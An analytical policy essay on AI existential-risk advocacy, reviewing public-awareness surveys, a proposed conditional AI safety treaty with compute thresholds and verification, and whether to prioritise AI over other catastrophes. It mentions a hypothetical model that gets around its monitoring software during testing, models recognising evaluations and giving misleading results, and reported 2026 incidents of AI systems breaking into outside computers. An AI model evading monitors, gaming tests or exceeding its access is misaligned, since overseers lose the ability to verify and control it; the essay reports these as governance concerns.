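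By June 2026 a parliamentary committee was asking much more direct questions, including what the government would do if AI became smarter than people and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026) replied in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* that there is no limit at which AI development becomes illegal, and pointed to the EU's AI Act. A Dutch institute was working on a proposal for a centre to advise politicians on AI's impact and safety, part of a wider AI plan for which the government had reserved no money. Members of parliament had evidently become more aware of the subject in three years, as Barten had hoped, but there was much less sign of the research money he expected to follow.

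### Whether an article or a talk changes minds

Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at the Observatory, tested whether existing articles and videos made people more aware of the risk. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) reports that 500 American and Dutch adults took part through Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. Each of ten groups of 50 read one article or watched one video. The articles came from American and Dutch news outlets, and the videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking.

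Before and after, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century. They also estimated the chance that AI would do so.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who ranked AI higher or named it for the first time | 40% on average; 26% to 64%, depending on the item |
| Average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, before | 13.5% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 20.3% |

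The first measure exaggerates the effect because it counts people who moved AI up the list but treats those who moved it down as unaffected. Suppose an article had no effect, but people answered a little carelessly, and 15 per cent ranked AI higher the second time while 15 per cent ranked it lower. By this measure, the article would still have raised awareness among 15 per cent of its readers. The average estimate avoids this problem because increases and decreases cancel out.

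Neither measure had a control group of people who answered the same questions twice but read something unrelated in between. Some participants may have given a higher number because they guessed what the researchers hoped for, or because they had thought about the question longer. Georgiadis also did not test how long the effect lasted. If half of it persisted, as in earlier research on persuasion, the average estimate would settle at about 17 per cent.

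Some items clearly worked better than others, since chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 26 and 64 per cent with 50 people in each group. Videos had more effect than articles, and the CNN report seemed to do especially well. One reader attributed this to Hawking's reputation, but another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the author James Barrat. The ten items differ in length, speaker and style, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters.

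*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares talk about his book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

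| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, which supports Barten's approach, since most of the public are newcomers. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it is weak evidence that the people who knew most were the least impressed. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, only about half of those present completed both surveys, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the event suggests that the Observatory had less to fear from inviting a sceptic than it thought, because estimates rose even though Kestin put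 the other side's arguments to Soares.

### How many Americans think of AI unprompted

A single article or talk reaches few people, so the Observatory has also tracked public opinion in the United States. It asks 300 American adults on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count. The fifth survey appears in the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

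| Survey | Share who named AI | 95% margin of sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points |

The margins come from the standard formula for random samples. If a share p of n people give an answer, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the latest survey this is the square root of 0.34 × 0.66 / 300, or about 2.7 points, and the margin is 1.96 times as large. The true share would then be between about 29 and 39 per cent, compared with 19 to 29 per cent in December 2025.

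The standard error of the difference between the two surveys is the square root of 2.5² + 2.7², or about 3.7 points, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The 10-point rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

The Observatory also suggested, more cautiously, that awareness is now rising faster, but the data do not establish this. If the last survey took place in August 2026 and awareness had risen steadily since April 2024, it would have been about 28.5 per cent in December 2025. The Observatory found 24 per cent, which is just within the margin of error of that figure.

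Sampling error is also the smallest problem. The formula for it assumes a random sample of Americans, which Prolific does not supply. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the earlier experiment, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and well educated and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This skew probably distorts the level more than the trend, unless liberal graduates noticed the news about AI sooner than everyone else. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not think the 34 per cent means much on its own.

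It attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems broke into outside organizations' computers. These seem to explain the rise better than any campaign does. The surveys covered Americans, while the Observatory did most of its early media work in the Netherlands, so they cannot measure the effect of its articles.

Far more people express concern about AI when a pollster mentions it first. The Future of Life Institute's *Progress on the EU AI Act*, a 2023 newsletter, mentions a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans considered AI an existential risk. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only 12 per cent had named AI unprompted in April. When Kestin and Soares put the same statement to their audience in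 March 2026, 93 per cent agreed before the talk began, though that audience was hardly typical.

These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. A prompted poll presents the idea and asks people for their opinion of it, and agreeing takes no effort. The Observatory's question tests whether people think of AI unprompted. Neither reliably shows how worried they are. Someone who lists AI third may consider extinction almost impossible, and someone who greatly fears AI would count as unaware if they feared nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more.

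A reader raised this objection to the December 2025 survey. Barten agreed in principle but doubted that it mattered much, because few people seriously believe in three other causes of extinction. He may be right about their beliefs, but respondents were asked for three events and could easily list war, disease and an asteroid.

### Awareness and the will to act

Another reader told the Existential Risk Observatory that its task was almost complete if a quarter of Americans already ranked AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. Barten disagreed because he thought majority support was still unlikely for rules aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to, for example, rules on job losses.

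Research on campaign messages supports his caution but casts doubt on his approach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested what would make people act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. One of the researchers works for the Centre for Future Generations, so two of the seven organizations have helped produce evidence on opposite sides of this question.

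In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This made people choose between messages, whereas they could have given every message a high mark if they had rated each one separately. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a reliable comparison.

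Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it did influence the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that millions of its viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

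The test only ranks messages against each other, so the weakest theme might still persuade many people if they saw nothing else. It also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message could pull down a theme's average. The mental-health theme's score, for example, rose to about zero when a message about an AI therapist was excluded. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style, but better messages about extinction might still have scored higher. The test also took place before the incidents of summer 2026, which gave people a real example of AI getting out of control.

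The surveys and the message test can both be accurate, because awareness and mobilization are different outcomes. People are aware of the risk if AI comes to mind as a possible cause of extinction, and mobilized only if that leads them to vote, write a letter or protest. Awareness among Americans rose between April 2024 and December 2025. Midway through that period, a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, found that people still considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

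The Observatory's best evidence that awareness of the risk is linked to support for strict measures is that people who are aware often support them, even a government-ordered pause in AI development. But it also finds such support among some people who are unaware. If support is about as common in both groups, making more people aware will not add many supporters.

How much this matters depends on which of Barten's five benefits one wants most. Message tests measure how the average person responds, and new researchers and donors are not average. An article that reaches 60,000 readers and persuades ten of them to work on AI safety has helped the field a great deal, even if it didn't interest the rest. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved today's AI safety community to act, and they suspect that its members are unusual in this respect. Warnings about extinction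 may therefore work well for recruiting people even if they are a poor way to win elections.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to concentrate on jobs and children instead. They expect this to make voters care more about AI and demand measures that also reduce the larger risks. The plan could fail if voters get only the protections they ask for, because a law that protects workers from automation does not oblige a developer to check whether it could lose control of a model. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it added bans on certain sexual images but did not change the rules on loss of control.

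Jobs may also mobilize people less well than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but seldom saw it as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Campaigners who warn about extinction are at least asking for the right thing, provided they call for a specific measure. The Observatory later proposed one, a conditional AI safety treaty.

### Panic and polarization

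Barten responded to fears of panic and politicization mainly by pointing to the calm reactions to earlier warnings. He also promised that the Observatory would follow the example of established research institutes and avoid spreading dangerous information.

Effective altruists were also wary of the media because journalists might misquote them or force their views into a ready-made story. The Observatory answered that more than 90 per cent of the few dozen mainstream media articles it had seen on existential risk did not have such problems. Opinion pieces largely avoid the danger because the organization writes them itself. One supporter worried instead that "existential risk" could become a buzzword that people attach to any proposal they like, but thought a few articles would hardly cause this.

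Georgiadis's experiment provides some evidence on whether warning the public could speed up an arms race, since people who learn that AI is extremely powerful might want their own country's armed forces to get it first. Participants became more worried about AI, but their support for military involvement in its development did not rise. Many of those who became more aware wanted the government to regulate AI. Neither of the experiment's two main indicators measured distress, so it provides less evidence on whether warnings cause panic.

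The evidence on polarization is mixed. All parties in the Dutch lower house voted for AI safety research, but the motion was modest and did not mention extinction. In the American message test, existential risk did badly with nearly every group, so it did not appeal strongly to just one side. However, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that reminders of death can make people hold their existing beliefs more firmly, which is one way warnings might divide them. Nobody seems to have tested whether warnings about AI have this effect over several years.

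The lack of a partisan split so far is weak reassurance for the diplomats and advisers who fear one, because parties have little reason to take opposite sides on an issue that decides few votes. The Observatory wants the issue to decide more votes, and if it succeeds, it will probably make polarization more likely.

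## The proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty

The Observatory asks politicians to adopt a treaty under which governments would pause AI development that became too dangerous. It first proposed the treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024, as Barten recalls in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews similar proposals and sets out what such a treaty should contain.

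The treaty is conditional because countries could keep developing AI until a public body found a particular model too risky. Barten built on the "if-then commitments" that the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended, which set out in advance what to do if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. He thought an immediate worldwide pause would be hard to win support for, since dangerous AI might still be far off and the technology does a lot of good. But he thought one more breakthrough might bring AI to human level within months, so governments should agree on the rules before they need them.

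### How the treaty would work

The treaty would regulate models above a threshold of training compute. Public AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would test each of these models during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check how well the company guards against theft and manages risk. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. Governments would verify all this by tracking chips and by finding and inspecting data centres. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, signatory governments would have to make sure its development paused.

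Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training will require 6 × 10^25 operations. The company rents 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. The cloud provider checks the company's identity and reports the order, and private auditors visit the company. Training would take 87 days and pass the threshold on day 15.

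The institute tests the model on days 30 and 60. In the second test, the model gets around its monitoring software. The company submits a safety case arguing that better monitoring would solve the problem, but the institute is not convinced, and the government orders a pause. The provider's next reports show that the chips have moved to other work, and foreign inspectors may come to confirm this.

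The treaty does not cover what happens after that. The company still has a partly trained model that someone could use or steal, and it does not know what would allow it to resume training.

Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can work only if the United States and China both join. Ideally, they would apply it to both military and civilian models, whereas the new UN bodies on AI deal only with civilian ones. Other countries might join in return for a share of AI's benefits or access to markets.

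### Where to set the threshold

The thresholds in four of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets the lowest.

| Threshold (operations) | Proposed by | Time to reach it with the imaginary company's 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 2 minutes |
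| 10^23 | Tolga Bilge | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 | Robert Trager and colleagues | 35 hours |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | 14.5 days |

The choice of threshold affects which existing models would be covered. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the third threshold but not PauseAI's, which is the same as the AI Act's. Some proposals add higher limits. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25.

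Scholefield and colleagues do not choose a number. They think researchers still have to work out the right level and which computing power to count, since companies also use it to refine a model after its main training and to run the model for users. The number would also need frequent revision as training becomes more efficient. Miotti and Wasil would review it at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months, which is far too often for governments to renegotiate a treaty. The safety institutes have the technical knowledge and, unlike the companies, do not sell products.

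This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves a political problem to technical bodies. The institutes belong to governments, so an American and a Chinese institute might each prefer a threshold that burdens the other country's companies more. Barten has acknowledged that the proposal leaves others to answer the crucial question of when to pause.

### Whether training compute still tracks danger

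Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easier to monitor than most alternatives because it requires expensive chips that few companies make. However, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

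A threshold of 10^26, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI used for reporting, would therefore have missed most of these models, but one of 10^25 might still catch many. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained on 30 November that a proposed 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's figures implied that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were at less than ten times the threshold, though its largest may be well above that.

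Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold outdated. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could match the imaginary model with fewer than 10^25 operations after about 20 months. To keep up, the institutes would have to lower the threshold by about 17 per cent every two months. Progress may now be faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years, though larger training runs may explain part of this.

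Companies can also make a model much more capable after its main training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan objected that this loss can be a poor guide to capability, as OpenAI's own models show. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

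A compute threshold that counted only the main training would have the same fault, so the institutes should count reinforcement learning too. They could also use the measures Kaplan prefers: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Scholefield and colleagues already allow for additional measures.

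They also make the reasonable point that the threshold only decides which models the institutes examine. Auditing some harmless models because the threshold is too low is better than missing a dangerous one because it is too high. That is a good reason to set it low and exempt clearly weak models, but Kaplan's figures give little reason to treat compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

### What an evaluation can show

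Institutes can show that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but showing that it cannot is much harder. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes in a test's wording can change the result, that nobody can list every way AI might do harm, and that Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but this holds only if the model performed as well as it could. The UN's Scientific Panel has since warned that leading models are getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results.

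The testing organization METR adds that some of the most important abilities, the skills a model needs to speed up AI research, are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These same skills might make a treaty's threshold out of date.

Barten suggested in 2024 that developers might have to show that a model's risk of escaping control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, which he compared with the standard for nuclear reactors. The American regulator's goal for reactor core damage is less strict, at 0.01 per cent a year, but core damage does not threaten everyone alive. If losing control of a model would kill all 8 billion people, a risk of 0.002 per cent a year would mean an average of 160,000 deaths a year for each model.

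No institute could confirm such a low risk by observation. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below 0.002 per cent, it would need to observe about 150,000 years of operation without an accident, for instance 150,000 identical copies running independently for a year. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

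The treaty's effect therefore depends on whether a pause requires proof of danger or only doubt about safety. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when the institutes determine that it does. A model that passes every test but might have recognized the tests meets neither condition. If doubt is enough for a pause, the treaty could stop nearly all advanced development until the science of testing improves, but if the institutes have to prove danger, almost any model could go ahead.

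### Whether governments could check on each other

A government that pauses its own companies will want to know that its rivals have done the same. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking, from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, satellite images and electricity use, inspections, and mechanisms built into the chips. The easiest methods also reveal the least. Customs records can show who bought chips, but someone usually has to examine the chips or their software to learn what the chips are computing.

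The amount of equipment a country would have to hide depends on the threshold. A secret run of 10^26 operations over six months would take about 16,000 H100 chips and, with cooling, perhaps 22 megawatts of power. A run of 10^25 would take 1,600 chips and about 2 megawatts, a load that is easy to overlook among ordinary factories. If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, the equipment needed for a given capability will shrink by two-thirds every year.

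Kaplan's disclosure set off a discussion of this problem on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the low figures very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and that because the disclosure referred to "most" Claude models, the strongest may have used more. Nesov is right that the disclosure does not make monitoring useless, but it is hard to avoid another commenter's conclusion that a pause cannot last as long if secret projects need fewer chips.

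Even in known data centres, a company can disguise forbidden training as permitted work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every task their chips perform and let auditors check the logs. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's chips, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, enough to carry out 10^25 operations in five days. With this accuracy, auditors could verify that a company had roughly halved its research, but not that it had stopped training large models.

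Governments would also have to trust each other's safety institutes. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so China might have to accept an American finding that an American model is safe, and vice versa. Inspectors can confirm that a company has obeyed a pause, but cannot easily confirm whether an institute should have ordered one.

### The alternative of stopping now

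*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is much more intelligent than people at every mental task, without waiting for an institute to find danger. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American group behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

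| | Conditional treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Allowed unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk | Banned above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Research on better algorithms | Not restricted | Banned if it advances superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Chips | Reports on sales and use; inspections | Authorities locate existing chips; more than 16 H100s together must be in a monitored facility |
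| Who decides | AI safety institutes | A council that the United States and China lead |
| End of restrictions | When the institutes no longer consider the risk unacceptable | After years of success in making AI safe, perhaps decades from now |

At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit is less extreme than it sounds. People could continue to use existing models, and developers could still make AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars.

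Scher and colleagues think anyone who plans to pause later is relying on a warning that may not come. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. If a model already has one when an institute tests it, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Each year of waiting also adds chips that governments would have to find. The accidents of summer 2026 support part of this argument, because they happened during tests. A treaty that relies on tests also needs to ensure that they are conducted safely.

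Scher and colleagues also have the stronger argument about research. If efficiency keeps tripling each year and nobody restricts research, what takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^21 in a little over eight years. A high-end gaming card can do that in about six months. No institute could inspect every home computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The conditional treaty addresses such efficiency gains only by lowering its threshold.

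Barten's main objection to an unconditional halt is that few governments would give up AI's benefits before they have evidence of danger. A halt would also sacrifice much for little gain if the danger turned out to be small or distant. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful technology and America's technological lead, and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these sacrifices and the risk of misuse. Someone who accepts the 10 per cent estimate and doubts that tests will give a warning has a strong reason to prefer the halt, but the conditional treaty is a reasonable choice for anyone who puts the chance at one in a million or expects clear warnings.

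### Political prospects in late 2026

Neither agreement is close to adoption. A reader of Otto's announcement pointed out that leading states rarely give up an advantage, as climate negotiations have shown, and that the United States and China see each other as strategic competitors. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Scholefield and colleagues think people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents.

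The two governments have since taken a small step in that direction. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The name overstates the agreement, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government calls it simply the AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

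The companies have moved closer to the idea of a conditional pause than the governments have. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November. But a company can abandon a voluntary limit when a competitor gets ahead, and neither proposal gives a public institute the power to order a pause.

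A channel for reporting incidents could be a first stage of either treaty. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Scholefield and colleagues with reporting, audits and checks on cloud customers. These measures would be useful even if no treaty followed. The first test of the channel will be whether the US and Chinese governments tell each other about an accident that embarrasses one of their companies.

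## Whether to work on every catastrophe or on AI first

Catastrophic risks require different policies, such as a treaty to keep AI systems under control or a grain reserve in case of a volcanic eruption. A group with a few employees can hardly work on both, so the seven organizations have had to choose what to prioritize.

### How the groups moved towards AI

In 2022 the Simon Institute explained why it worked on risk in general instead of specific threats such as advanced AI or engineered pathogens. It wrote that this approach "better suits the international discourse" and would keep others from seeing the institute as too partisan. A year later it narrowed its work to AI because, according to Digital Watch, it recognized AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time".

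That is a good reason to work on AI, but it doesn't explain why a small institute should stop working on pandemics. It also doesn't address the earlier worry about seeming partisan. Events probably resolved that worry, because by 2023 governments were preparing to negotiate the Global Digital Compact and diplomats needed to understand AI whatever they thought of existential risk. Giving What We Can's page *Simon Institute* still gives the institute's mission as reducing global catastrophic risks, and describes AI as its current work.

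The Existential Risk Observatory shifted at least as far toward AI, since its count of newspaper articles, its surveys and its treaty proposal are all about AI. The Swiss fellowship shifted less. In 2024, under the name Pivotal Research, it still offered mentors in biosecurity as well as AI safety and AI governance.

The Global Challenges Foundation still works on a wide range of risks. Its latest report covers threats from climate change to asteroids, but includes AI only in military decisions. According to the report, man-made risks are so closely connected that nobody can deal with them "in isolated silos".

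### The case for AI first

The case for working on AI first depends on three premises: that AI is the most probable cause of an existential catastrophe, that it is changing faster than other risks, and that the time to shape its rules is short.

The best-known estimates support the first premise. Some are from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The others come from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, tried to persuade each other.

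| Estimate | AI | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | about 17% |
| Specialists, median: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, median: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 1% |

All three put AI well ahead of nuclear war, but Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', partly because he also counts disasters that people survive but never recover from. The order can change for smaller catastrophes. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2 per cent. Someone who cares most about preventing extinction therefore has more reason to start with AI than someone who mainly wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths.

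Ord later kept his overall estimate of one in six. Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports that he thought the war in Ukraine had raised the nuclear risk, while the risk from AI was lower in some respects and higher in others. It seemed lower because companies were focusing on chatbots, which do not act on their own. That reason no longer holds, because companies now sell AI agents that do.

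Other recent studies are less useful for ranking the risks. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) covers a *Lancet* study that lists nuclear war and malicious AI use among 17 threats to health and describes both as capable of ending humanity. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both is low. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview with a co-chair of the *Lancet* commission on such threats, explains that a threat is included if it is forecast to take more than a billion years of life over 75 years. That equals 25 million people dying 40 years early, so the list can also include tobacco and obesity.

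The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compared AI risks only with each other. They gave 18 of those risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, but the definition of catastrophe is also broad and, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

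There is stronger evidence for the second premise. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030, but AI did so in 2025. The risk from volcanoes is steadier. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that implies about a 1.8 per cent chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in every decade. A group that waits until 2036 to start work on volcanoes will have missed one decade of that unchanging risk. If it waits that long to start on AI, companies and governments may already have made the decisions that matter. However, advice on AI also goes out of date quickly, while a plan for feeding people after an eruption will still be usable in 20 years.

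The third premise is the hardest to test. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 opened a brief window of attention, but that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. It adds that industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did in 2023. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says the new UN bodies are mostly powerless but could set important agendas. If so, early advice on those agendas may be worth more than later advice.

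But advocates tend to see such windows often. In 2022 the Simon Institute described a "rare window of opportunity" to get the UN to address existential risk in general, because it considered 17 of the 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda* directly relevant to longtermist goals. Governments adopted weaker versions of several, and the institute changed its focus a year later. Other risks have deadlines too. The Sendai Framework ends in 2030, and anyone who wants its successor to cover volcanic winters will have to persuade governments before then.

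### The One Earth horizon scan

Supporters of working on every catastrophe argue that the risks share causes, that institutions built for one risk help with others, and that forecasts of any single risk are too weak to justify working on it alone. The most recent evidence on shared causes is a horizon scan published in *One Earth* in November 2026, led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge. It covered emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a risk that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or government.

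Jehn (2025), one of the participants, describes the process in *What could go wrong?* In 2024 the organizers asked 32 scientists to submit issues they thought were going unnoticed. The group received 96 and kept the 15 that most members considered the most important. Cremades (2026), another participant, lists the 15 issues in order of their expert scores.

| Rank | Issue | How it could contribute to a catastrophe |
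|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | Faster decisions with less human oversight |
| 2 | Weak state capacity | Debt and distrust limit governments' response |
| 3 | Cascading food-system failures | A local shock spreads and causes famine |
| 4 | Climate-driven displacement | Migration, hunger and conflict worsen each other |
| 5 | Uncertain future of the ocean carbon sink | Oceans may absorb less carbon dioxide and heat |
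| 6 | Declining ability to establish what is true | Societies cannot agree on a response |
| 7 | Stronger surveillance states | Citizens lose the freedom to change course |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | More people can develop biological weapons |
| 9 | Collapse of truth through AI | Fabricated material spreads confusion and mistrust |
| 10 | Collisions in orbit | Debris destroys essential satellites |
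| 11 | Destruction of trade hubs | Shortages lead to export bans and conflict |
| 12 | Radicalization after ecological damage | Authoritarian politics makes environmental repair harder |
| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | Much of the tropics becomes dangerously hot |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight | Countries escalate a conflict unintentionally |
| 15 | Sudden end of solar geoengineering | Temperatures rise by several degrees in a short time |

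Cremades counts five issues that centre on AI and six on climate change. Four of the AI issues are obvious from their names, and the fifth is probably surveillance, which increasingly relies on facial recognition. Food failures are probably the sixth climate issue. Cremades also points out that many of the issues would damage the food supply, and that nearly all of them depend on whether institutions have the capacity and legitimacy to respond.

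This supports the foundation's view that the risks are connected. But the scan collected expert judgements about the connections and did not measure how much of the total risk those connections account for. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* offers a framework for how features of the global system add to the danger, but it also cannot show how large the effect is.

The list also leaves out the danger that most worries the groups that put AI first, which is that an AI system could escape human control. All of its AI issues involve people using the technology to fight, spy or deceive. The scientists were looking for neglected issues, and many people had already written about loss of control, so its absence doesn't show that they thought it unlikely.

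### Shared defences and weak forecasts

Food planning is the best example of a defence that works against several catastrophes. A plan to feed people with grain meant for livestock would help after a nuclear war, an eruption or the loss of a major trade hub. Capable governments help with almost every risk, including AI. Defences against losing control of AI overlap least with the others, because the tests that might reveal the danger in advance have few other uses. But an institution can work very well while serving only one purpose, as the asteroid warning network does.

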